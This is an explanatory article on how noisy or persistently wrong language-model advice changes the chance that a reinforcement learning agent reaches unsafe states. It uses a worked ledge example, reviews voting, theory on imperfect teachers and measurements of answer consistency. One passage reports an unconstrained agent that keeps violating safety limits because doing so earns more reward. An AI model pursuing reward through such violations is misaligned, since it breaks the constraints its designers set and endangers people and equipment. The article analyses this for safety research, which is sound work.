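# How noisy language-model guidance affects safety in reinforcement learning

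## Reinforcement learning, unsafe states and advice from language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a driving simulator, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring the most reward. The method has produced programs that play board games at a world-class level and control robots capably, but it is slow. An agent with no prior knowledge may need millions of steps to learn a task, and many of its early actions turn out badly.

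Large language models learn to predict how a text continues by training on enormous amounts of text. That text includes plenty about dangers such as ledges, traffic and hot stoves, so since the early 2020s researchers have used these models to advise reinforcement learning agents, which might otherwise have to discover such dangers by trial and error. Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can also serve as advisers. The advice is sometimes wrong, and it can change when the same question is asked twice. Learning by trial and error already involves a lot of chance, and an inconsistent adviser may add more, leading the agent into dangerous situations more often.

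### An agent on a ledge

Suppose a simulated robot must walk 20 steps along a narrow ledge. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, either a position from 0 to 20 or "fallen". At each position it has two possible *actions*, stepping along the ledge or stepping off it. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the far end or falls.

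The robot earns a *reward* of 1 for each step along the ledge and nothing for a fall. The *return* is the total over the episode: 20 for a full crossing, 7 for a robot that falls on its eighth step. In longer tasks researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview of the field, works through the case of a discount factor γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so taking longer slightly reduces the return. On a ledge of known length, γ can be 1.

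An *unsafe state* is one that the designers want the agent to rarely or never reach, here "fallen". The *hazard* is the probability that the next step leads into an unsafe state. On a dry ledge, it equals the probability that the robot steps outward. Reward and harm are different quantities, although a fall affects both. If the robot had a third action, standing still, a robot that never moved would have a return of zero and would never fall. A study that reports only a lower return therefore doesn't show whether the agent reached an unsafe state.

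### Chance before any advice

Some of the randomness comes from the environment. The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a standard test task and the published task most similar to the ledge, puts the agent on a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one side. An optional setting makes the ground slippery, so the agent sometimes moves at right angles to its chosen direction. The foundation's *Frozen Lake* is slippery in the same way, but has holes in the ice. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone that heads north past a building and, with some probability, is pushed into the wall by the wind. Likewise, even a faultless policy has a hazard above zero on a wet ledge.

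The learning method also adds randomness. An agent finds out what an action does only by taking it, so the algorithms include *exploration*, which means choosing actions that do not currently look best. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return that follows each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except on a fraction of steps, where it acts at random. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls DQN's human-level play on Atari games in 2015 a turning point. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. It raises the probabilities of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far one update can move them.

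Both algorithms also use neural networks whose initial settings are random, so two runs of the same program have different early experiences and may end with different policies. Researchers repeat runs with different *seeds*, the starting numbers of the random generator, to see how much of a result is luck. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained every method with 20 seeds and measured the margin of error on the average final score. The margin was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which gave a narrower margin than all 20 runs did. If an advised agent looks more or less erratic in a small experiment, the difference may therefore be mostly luck.

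These sources of chance affect each other. A slip on the ledge changes what the robot experiences, that experience changes its policy, and the new policy changes which states it visits next. Advice becomes part of this loop, which is one reason its effect is hard to predict.

Accidents tend to be most frequent while an agent is exploring. A robot that has learned to cross but acts at random on one step in ten still moves outward on one step in twenty, while an untrained robot does so about half the time. On two of the navigation tasks in CRAX, every safety-constrained method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training noticeably exceeded its safety limit. They attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. Exploration is also a problem in Cliff Walking, where Q-learning, the older algorithm on which DQN builds, learns the shortest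 route, right along the edge. That route is best if the agent never takes a random step, but it is a poor choice while the agent is still exploring.

### A budget for harm

Safe reinforcement learning gives harm a number of its own. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the usual formulation. Alongside the reward r, the environment issues a cost c, which can be as simple as 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

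maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over episodes and d is the budget. With γ = 1, the expected cost on the ledge is just the probability of a fall per crossing, and d = 0.05 permits one fall in twenty crossings. Many algorithms solve this by putting a price λ on cost. They train the agent on r − λc, raise λ while the average cost exceeds the budget, and lower it when there is room to spare.

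In this literature, "safe" usually means that a policy's cost stays within a budget, which is a weaker standard than the word suggests. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, call a policy safe if its cost per episode stays below 25. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits the cost at every step, and they note that it is hard to satisfy by learning alone. Any safety figure also needs a time span because, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, an event with a very small chance at each moment will happen sooner or later if the system runs for long enough.

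It also matters whether the agent stays safe throughout training. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reserves the term "safe exploration" for methods in which every policy is safe, including the intermediate ones. Few methods meet that standard. Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods on a CRAX task where a humanoid robot must keep below a speed limit. All four finished within the safety budget, but three had exceeded it during training, which a table of final results would not show.

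An agent can also still be unsafe at the end of training. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an algorithm with no safety constraint was still breaking the safety limits at that point on a quadrotor task and an air hockey task, because breaking them earned more reward. Better advice during exploration might not fix this, since the reward itself favours the violation. Safety during training matters more on hardware, where a fall can destroy the robot, than in a simulator, where it only wastes some computing time.

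### Where the adviser enters

The most direct form of guidance is *action advice*, in which the language model suggests an action, or gives a probability for each action, when the agent is choosing what to do. This advice is usually temporary. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM4Teach, in which the agent at first follows the language model closely and then relies on it less and less. *SARAD* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving. The language model picks the action when a standard agent would explore by acting at random, and it makes a smaller share of the decisions later in training.

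An adviser can also propose *subgoals* ("reach the post halfway along") and leave the individual steps to the agent. In SayCan, a robot system that Schoepp and colleagues discuss, the language model generates several candidate subgoals at each stage, and a separate estimate of each one's chance of success helps decide between them. The language model is still used after training, so its mistakes can affect the working robot. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a language model only during training. It stores subgoals from occasional queries in a memory, together with the agent's own experience, and uses both to adjust the learning signal. The adjustment fades to almost nothing once the agent outperforms the guidance.

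Other designs change the reward rather than the agent's choices. The adviser may *score or rank progress*. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a study of simulated driving, includes a variant that adds the language model's score to the environment's reward. The scores are never negative, so they can encourage a manoeuvre but cannot penalise one. RL-VLM-F, another system in the survey by Schoepp and colleagues, has a vision-language model rank the images in each pair by how well they match the task, then trains a reward model on the rankings. In these designs, the trained agent can run without the adviser, but its policy still reflects what it learned from the scores or rankings.

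Finally, a language model can *write the reward code*. Eureka, also in that survey, generates several candidate reward programs, trains a policy on each, keeps the best program and prompts the language model to improve it. Eureka calls the language model between training runs, not at individual steps.

Schoepp and colleagues are optimistic about action advice in particular. They argue that it need not be perfect, because even occasionally correct advice can reduce the time an agent spends exploring. That argument concerns speed, but when an agent is near an unsafe state, such as a ledge, occasional bad advice matters too. Whether the system has a *shield*, a component that blocks dangerous actions before they happen, may matter more than the quality of the advice.

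### Sampling noise and persistent error

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. The temperature T sets how much room chance has:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the adviser on the ledge must answer "along" or "outward", and its score for "along" is higher by 2. It answers "outward" 2% of the time at T = 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. This variation between answers to the same prompt is *sampling noise*, and averaging reduces it. If the designers draw five independent answers at T = 1 and follow the majority, the error rate drops from 12% to 1.4%.

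If the scores are reversed, perhaps because the prompt describes the ledge badly, the adviser is wrong 88% of the time at T = 1. Halving the temperature raises that to 98%, and taking the majority of five answers at T = 1 raises it to about 99%. This is *persistent error*, a mistake the adviser repeats each time it is asked, and both remedies for sampling noise make it worse.

Language models' answers mix random error with consistent bias. Schoepp and colleagues mention a model that can state the correct strategy for rock-paper-scissors, playing each option equally often, but still favours Rock when it plays. Any single answer looks random, but collecting more answers does not remove the bias towards Rock.

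The form of guidance can also make a random error persist. When the agent consults a language model at every step, the model samples a new answer each time, so a wrong answer at step 5 need not recur at step 6. Reward code is sampled once and then used at every step of training. A mistake in it lasts for the whole run, even if the model would have written the line correctly in nine other attempts.

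### The hypothesis in two links

The claim that noisy advice endangers the agent combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that guidance adds variance to the agent's learning, and the second is that the added variance makes unsafe states more likely.

Whether guidance adds variance depends on what it replaces. *SARAD* replaces random exploration with a language model, and an adviser that is wrong 12% of the time is much less erratic than random choice. By contrast, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), which studies computer network defence, found that a language-model teacher sped up learning but the guided agent showed notably higher variance than plain PPO, especially between about episodes 5,200 and 6,600. The same agent also became extremely confident in a single action, so its choices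 became less random even though its results varied more. A claim about variance is therefore clear only if it specifies whether it refers to the advice, the actions, the returns or the outcomes across seeds.

It also helps to distinguish the quality of guidance from the variance of the learning signal it produces. *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?* (2026) formally defines a separate quantity for each. Its theory is about training language models to reason, not about agents in physical tasks, but the distinction applies to both.

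Whether variance leads to harm is equally unsettled. If the robot could cross the ledge safely with either short or long steps, an adviser that switched between them at random would make crossing times vary without changing the risk of a fall. An adviser that always answers "outward" at step 12 adds no variance, but a robot that follows this advice falls on every crossing.

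## How wrong advice changes the chance of an unsafe state: calculations

Part of the hypothesis follows from arithmetic. If an adviser sometimes suggests a dangerous action, the effect on safety depends on how dangerous the agent's own choices are, and that changes as the agent trains. The 20-step ledge is simple enough that the effect can be calculated exactly.

### Mixing two hazards

Suppose that at every step a weighted coin decides whether the robot follows its own policy or the adviser. The probability that the adviser decides is the *advice weight*, w. The robot's own choice takes it off the ledge with probability h_agent, and the adviser's choice does so with probability h_adviser. A fall on the next step means either that the agent decided and stepped outward, or that the adviser decided and sent it outward. Adding the two probabilities gives the mixed hazard:

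h = (1 − w) · h_agent + w · h_adviser

The robot survives one step with probability 1 − h. If the steps are independent and the hazard stays the same, it survives H steps with probability (1 − h)^H, so the chance of at least one fall is

P(fall) = 1 − (1 − h)^H

An adviser's hazard is the probability that its advice leads to an unsafe state. If an adviser picks the wrong action 30% of the time, and one in three of those mistakes leads off the ledge while the others only waste time, its hazard is 0.10. Training methods that prepare for the worst case assume every mistake is the most damaging one available.

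The table shows how an adviser with a hazard of 0.10 affects two agents when it decides half of their steps (w = 0.5). As before, the return is the number of steps along the ledge.

| Who decides | Hazard per step | Chance of a fall in 20 steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent alone | 0.02 | 33% | 16.3 |
| Trained agent and adviser | 0.06 | 71% | 11.1 |
| Beginner alone | 0.20 | 99% | 4.0 |
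| Beginner and adviser | 0.15 | 96% | 5.4 |

The same adviser more than doubles the trained agent's chance of falling but slightly reduces the beginner's. The beginner still falls on almost every crossing, but it gets further with advice.

Subtracting h_agent from both sides of the first formula gives h − h_agent = w(h_adviser − h_agent). Advice therefore reduces the hazard only when the adviser's hazard is lower than the agent's, and the size of the change is proportional to the advice weight w. If the agent's hazard drops from 0.20 to 0.02 during training and the adviser's stays at 0.10, advice makes falls more frequent once the agent's hazard is below 0.10. This is a good reason to fade the adviser out, as LLM4Teach and SARAD do, though a fade that follows a fixed schedule may end long after the agent has become safer than the adviser.

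Because the hazard accumulates over a crossing, it can be at most 0.0026 per step if the agent is to fall in no more than one crossing in twenty. An adviser with a hazard of 0.10 could then decide only about one step in 39, even if the agent never stepped outward on its own.

### Where the mistakes fall

The assumptions of independent steps and a constant hazard are convenient but often wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) used them to model how AI agents fail at software tasks. Under these assumptions, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the constant-hazard assumption because Gus Hamilton had found declining hazards for every model in the data.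 *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then proved that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish such a decline, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve.

The ledge can produce this illusion too. Suppose the adviser is always right on half of all ledges and wrong on one step in five on the others, which keeps its average hazard at 0.10. With w = 0.5, the trained agent falls on 18% of crossings on the first group of ledges and 90% on the second. It falls on 54% of crossings overall, compared with 71% in the table. The hazard is constant on every ledge, but across all crossings it appears to drop from 6% at the first step to about 2% at the twentieth, because most of the robots still walking by then are on ledges where the adviser is always right.

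Clustered errors can also make a fall more likely. Suppose the adviser wrongly sends the robot outward at the same two positions on every crossing and is right at the other 18. Its error rate is again 0.10, but the chance of a fall rises to 80%, because the robot has to get past two steps with a hazard of 0.51 each.

The average error rate therefore doesn't determine the risk. If sampling noise is equally likely at every step, the risk is 71%. Persistent errors can make it lower if they cluster on certain crossings, or higher if they cluster at points that every crossing has to pass.

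A model's error rate can also depend on how much it is asked to do at once. In four experiments, Zhao had two open language models work through the same opening steps, once as part of a short task and once as part of a task twice as long. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task every time, and the largest part of the drop appeared to come from the longer lists in the prompt. If the same is true of action advice, an error rate measured on short plans will be too low for long ones.

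### Noise near an edge

In the examples above, advice changes both the average behaviour and its spread. To isolate the effect of the spread, suppose the robot's foot lands on average 2 centimetres inside the edge, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The foot then lands past the edge on 2.3% of steps.

Now suppose an adviser adds a correction to each step. The corrections average zero, so they don't push the robot inward or outward overall, but they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Independent variances add, so the total variance is 2 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41 centimetres. The foot now lands past the edge on 7.9% of steps. The hypothesis is correct in this case, since noise alone more than triples the chance of landing past the edge.

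Extra variance makes a mostly safe agent less safe, but it makes a mostly unsafe agent slightly safer. If the robot's average step lands 1 centimetre past the edge, it misses the ledge 84% of the time without the noise and 76% with it, because the extra variation sometimes brings the foot back onto the ledge. If the average step lands exactly on the edge, the robot misses 50% of the time in both cases.

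A persistent error of the same size raises the hazard more than a random one. An adviser that always pushes the foot 1 centimetre outward adds no variance, but it raises the hazard from 2.3% to 16%. Averaging five independent corrections would cut the noisy adviser's hazard from 7.9% to 3.4%, but it would not reduce the persistent error.

The effect of random advice also depends on how the system combines it with the robot's own proposal, since the same amount of randomness can raise the hazard when the advice is added and lower it when the two are averaged. If the adviser proposes a complete foot position, with the same average and spread as the robot's, and the system takes the midpoint, the variance halves. The hazard then drops to 0.2%, a tenth of what it was without the adviser.

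### The variance of returns

Studies often report how much an agent's returns vary, and it is tempting to read a larger spread as a sign of danger. The law of total variance shows why that can mislead. For a return G and an action a,

Var(G) = E[Var(G | a)] + Var(E[G | a])

The first term is the variation that remains once the action is fixed, and the second is the variation that comes from choosing different actions. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, applies this step by step to separate the randomness of the environment from that of the policy. If one of two actions has an expected return lower by Δ, and the policy picks it with probability ε, the choice contributes

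ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The variance is largest at ε = ½, where the policy is equally likely to be right or wrong, and shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes consistently right or wrong. Suppose Δ is fixed at 1 for a single choice, and an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time makes that choice half the time. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time becomes wrong 6% of the time, and the variance rises from 0.02 to 0.06. An agent that chooses at random becomes wrong 30% of the time, and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.21. An agent that is wrong 90% of the time becomes safer, because it is now wrong only half the time, but its variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

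Whole crossings show the same split. The standard deviation of the trained agent's return is 6.2 alone and 7.4 with the adviser. The beginner's also rises, from 4.3 to 5.4, even though it falls slightly less often with advice. This is because its unaided crossings are all similarly short, whereas with advice a few get a long way. A flawless adviser would lower the trained agent's standard deviation to 4.9 and its chance of a fall to 18%. Advice can therefore raise or lower the spread of returns, and we can't tell from the direction of that change alone whether the agent fell more or less often.

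Li also points out that spreading choices over equally good actions adds nothing to the variance of returns.

### Compared with random exploration

The calculations so far compare the adviser with the agent's own policy. In practice, advice often replaces random exploration, which is much easier to improve on. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) uses a program written by a language model to recommend actions during a DQN agent's exploration steps. The agent acts at random with probability ε/2, follows the program with probability ε/2, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest.

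The robot that has learned to cross but acts at random on one step in ten has a hazard of 0.05, so it falls on 64% of crossings. If the adviser with a hazard of 0.10 takes over half of the exploration steps, the chance of a fall drops to 46%, and if it takes over all of them, to 18%. The same adviser made the trained agent in the table much less safe, but it helps here because it replaces actions that are no better than a coin toss.

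The adviser can be safer than random exploration unusually easily on the ledge, because half of all random actions there are fatal. In an environment where only one random action in twenty leads to an unsafe state, the same adviser would be twice as dangerous as random exploration. An experiment that compares an advised agent only with a randomly exploring one cannot show whether the advice would also be safer than the agent's learned policy.

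### Five answers instead of one

Asking the adviser several times and following the majority is a cheap way to reduce sampling noise. With two possible answers, a majority of five is wrong when at least three of them are. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability of that is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009

so the error rate falls from 10% to 0.9%. For the trained agent on the ledge, this brings the chance of a fall down from 71% to 25%, which is better than the 33% it manages alone. Voting has turned a harmful adviser into a useful one.

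If the adviser is always wrong in one tenth of the states and always right in the rest, the five answers agree in every state, so voting leaves the error rate at 10%. Real advisers probably fall somewhere in between. If an adviser is always wrong in 5% of states and random errors in the others bring its total error rate to 10%, a vote lowers that rate to 5.1%, because it removes nearly all of the random errors but none of the persistent ones.

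A common way to describe the middle ground is the average correlation ρ between errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses it to calculate how many independent votes N answers are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, eight answers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and five are equivalent to about 2.3. The study also gave each voter a different reasoning strategy to make the errors less alike, but reports that this failed. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the matching formula for the variance of the share of correct votes, p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where p is the probability that one answer is correct. As N grows, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero, so beyond a certain point more votes barely reduce it.

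Asking different models may not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes are especially common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. These results come from question answering, so the exact figures may not carry over to action advice. Still, they are a reason to doubt any safety calculation that multiplies several advisers' error rates as if their errors were independent.

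### Advice changes what the agent learns

The calculations above treat the agent's own hazard as given. During training, however, advice also determines which states the agent visits, and therefore what it can learn.

Advice can help by giving the beginner more practice on the far part of the ledge. The beginner reaches position 15 on 8.7% of crossings with advice and 3.5% without it, or about two and a half times as often. But an agent that has always had help near the edge may have little experience of getting away from it alone, which is a drawback once the advice stops.

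*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how mistakes can compound when a program learns by copying an expert. Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Its first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes further mistakes. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is as many as 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if one mistake did not lead to others.

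Their remedy is to let the learner control some of the steps while the expert still labels the right action, so that the training data include the learner's own mistakes. They collect the data with the same kind of mixture as in the ledge example, and the expert's weight shrinks over time. The extra penalty from the learner's errors then grows roughly in proportion to T, if the expert could recover from an error within a few steps. The expert often could on a wide road, but not after a fall off a ledge. The method also assumes good labels. If a language model with persistent errors supplies them, the learner will copy those errors more thoroughly.

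Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give a bound for reinforcement learning with a teacher that sometimes takes over. They compare the states visited during shared control with those the student would visit alone. The difference is at most

βγ/(1 − γ) × D

where γ is the discount factor, D is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and β is the share of that difference that occurs while the teacher is in control. Less intervention therefore means a tighter limit on the mismatch. The limit is loose, though. For the trained agent and its adviser on the ledge, with γ = 0.99, it comes to 7.9, while two sets of visiting probabilities can never differ by more than 2 on this measure. The formula is more useful for its direction than for its numbers.

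Kadkol and Wong tested what happens when an agent absorbs flawed advice before it starts learning. In a simulated task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. They took an advice program that solved the task and replaced one or two of its skills, such as finding the box, with random actions. In one method, the agent first trained on the program's actions in successful attempts. It did well at first by imitating them, but its return fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. With one faulty skill, the return had recovered to only 0.4–0.7 by 2 million steps.

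In the second method, the agent learned from the program which situations were promising, but started with no preference for any action. Its return did not collapse, and with most single faults it reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. An agent with no advice learned almost nothing. Each result is an average over five seeds, and the task has no unsafe states, so the results measure lost reward, not harm. They suggest that a flawed adviser can still usefully guide an agent toward promising situations, even when its individual actions are not worth copying.

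### What theory proves about imperfect teachers

*Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) studied the question before language models could give advice. In its algorithm, several teachers vote on an action for each state. In each round of training, the student follows a mixture of that vote and its own policy, and the teachers' weight βᵢ shrinks from round to round. The student then updates its policy with REGAL.C, an existing algorithm that estimates how the environment works and uses that estimate to plan.

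They measure *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with an optimal policy. The ratio ρ (here not a correlation) is the teacher's regret divided by that of a student learning alone. It is 0 for a perfect teacher and above 1 for a teacher that does worse than unaided learning. Their main theorem takes the known limit on REGAL.C's regret and multiplies it by

1 − β + ρβ

where β is the smallest teacher weight in any round. This has the same form as the mixed hazard, a weighted average of the student (1) and the teacher (ρ). Good teachers reduce the limit and bad ones raise it.

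In the paper's experiments, the teacher's weight halved in each of ten rounds, ending at about 0.001. According to the theorem, at that weight a perfect teacher lowers the upper limit by 0.1%, and a teacher ten times worse than unaided learning raises it by 0.9%. The 0.9% figure is too optimistic because the proof subtracts one upper limit from another, which is not valid in general. Based on the paper's own breakdown of the regret, a cautious calculation for a bad teacher uses the largest weight, 0.5, which gives a factor of 5.5. The conclusion that bad teachers do harm still stands, but the theorem is not good evidence that the harm is small.

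The paper also gives a condition for *negative transfer*, where knowledge from one task makes learning another task worse. The inequality includes rewards on both tasks, but the terms for the old task cancel, so transfer is negative if the teacher's policy gets less reward on the new task than the student's own policy. Even a good teacher meets this condition once the student is better, just as the adviser on the ledge makes the agent less safe once the agent's own hazard drops below 0.10.

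In three simulated tasks, Zhan and colleagues tested teachers that advised at random and teachers that always recommended the worst action. Students with these teachers did worse than an unaided student during learning, but still reached optimal behaviour as the advice faded.

The important assumption for safety is that the environment is "weakly communicating", which means roughly that the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run, so no mistake is permanent. The theorem could cover a robot that someone puts back on the ledge after each fall, but it would count each fall only as lost reward and would not limit the number of falls. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) has a similar limitation. It bounds how far the return of a teacher-student mixture can differ from the teacher's, but explicitly does not claim that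 the mixture meets its safety constraints.

Xue and colleagues limit the expected safety cost during training. Their teacher takes over only if its long-run reward, minus a penalty for safety violations, would exceed the student's by more than a set threshold. The expected cost is then at most the teacher's own cost, plus a term that grows with the threshold and another that grows with how much more reward the teacher and student together earn than the teacher alone. This guarantee is weak if the teacher often crashes, because the teacher's own cost is then large, although they describe the guarantee as independent of the teacher's performance. In simulated driving with strong, medium and weak teachers, their method had lower safety costs during training than two earlier methods, over four seeds. The teachers were trained driving policies, not language models.

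Theoretical safety guarantees require more of the adviser when mistakes are permanent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure safety as the ledge formula does, by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) says the agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is careless.

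In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies an agent that hands a decision to an adviser whenever it isn't sure that its own choice is safe. Kosoy proves that the agent can learn to act well while asking only rarely, provided that the adviser meets two conditions. The adviser must never enter a trap, a state that permanently destroys long-term value. It must also choose the best action with at least some small probability, which means it can fail to choose the best action most of the time.

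A language model that samples its answers does not meet the second condition, because at any temperature above zero, the formula for token probabilities gives every possible answer some chance, including "outward". Excluding unlikely answers would remove the rare errors, but not a persistent error in which "outward" is the most likely answer.

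## How much language models vary when asked the same thing twice

The calculations for the ledge depended on how an adviser's errors divide between sampling noise and persistent error. The direct way to measure this is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answer changes. Researchers usually report either the *flip rate*, the share of answers that differ from the most common one, or the *agreement*, the probability that two answers match. Most have tested models that judge text, but a few have asked models to choose an action repeatedly, which is closer to what an adviser does.

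### Repeated choices of action

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, had three models (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini) attempt each task ten times at temperature 1. The tasks included household chores in a text-based simulator and online shopping. Attempts at the same chore soon diverge, so the fifth action in one may be a response to a different situation from the fifth action in another. The researchers therefore compared actions only where several attempts had reached the same state.

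In one chore, Qwen had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. It started five attempts by looking around and the other five by walking to a countertop, so two attempts picked at random agreed on the first action only 44% of the time. After reaching a second countertop, all ten attempts continued in the same way and succeeded. The disagreement did little harm because it came while the model was searching, when either choice was reasonable.

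On the household tasks, the models acted more consistently when they succeeded more often, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.83. On the shopping tasks, the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.40, and the models failed some tasks on every attempt while acting much the same way each time.

How often an adviser repeats its answer does not show whether its usual answer is right. With two possible actions and an error rate of p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an adviser that is wrong 12% of the time and one that is wrong 88% of the time both give the same answer twice 79% of the time. If the adviser decided half of the trained agent's steps on the ledge, the robot would fall on 77% of crossings with the 12% error rate and on practically all of them with the 88% error rate.

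Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 office tasks at temperature 1. From run to run, the models used much the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The details they gave those tools, such as names and search terms, varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

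The varying details did not predict failure in those tasks, but they might on a robot. In the household simulator that Ma and colleagues used, 41–60% of the steps were "go to" commands, in which only the detail specifies the destination. For a robot on a ledge, the detail would be which direction to move.

A model can also fail to give an answer. In *ARIA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested a car's infotainment system in six scenarios, five times each. Three scenarios ended the same way every time. In each of two others, one of the five runs stopped with an error before the model reached a verdict. A reinforcement-learning agent that takes advice from a model would need a rule for what to do when the model gives none.

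### Repeated judgements

An adviser that scores an agent's progress does much the same job as a model that judges text. For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. Yagubyan made the test hard by deliberately choosing pairs of similar quality. The average flip rate was 13.6%. Most questions were more stable, with a median flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had a flip rate above 20%.

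The 13.6% probably overstates the sampling noise, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats. A judge that always prefers the first answer would change its verdict whenever the order changed, even with no sampling noise.

The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%). Each majority came from 50 answers, which removes most of the sampling noise except on near-ties. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from lasting differences between the models, which asking either model again would not resolve.

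A language model's judgments can vary even at temperature zero. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at that setting to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a standard test, and repeated the identical comparison for a total of three runs. Between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts switched among win, tie and loss, while the overall score moved by only about one point. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

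Outcomes changed most often when the two answers were closely matched. When a separate run had rated the two answers equal, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one of them. Different judges agreed with each other less than reruns of the same judge did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, reruns of GPT-4.1 scored 0.76, while pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.44 and 0.55.

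Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs of answers when their order was reversed. This measure reflects both randomness and a preference for answers in one position. People were inconsistent on about a third of difficult pairs.

Scores are much more stable on some tasks. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a model graded transcripts of 50 oral programming exams five times each. About 98% of the variation in scores came from differences between the exams and only 2% from regrading. This suggests that a model can grade consistently when the work varies widely in quality. An agent's successive states are often nearly identical, so a model may score its progress less consistently.

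None of these experiments trained an agent on the answers, so they measure how noisy an adviser would be but not how much harm the noise would cause. The harm depends partly on how the agent uses the answers. If the adviser chooses actions, one flipped answer at the edge can cause a fall. If it supplies rewards, the agent learns from thousands of scores, and random flips may partly cancel out, as they did in Yorke's totals.

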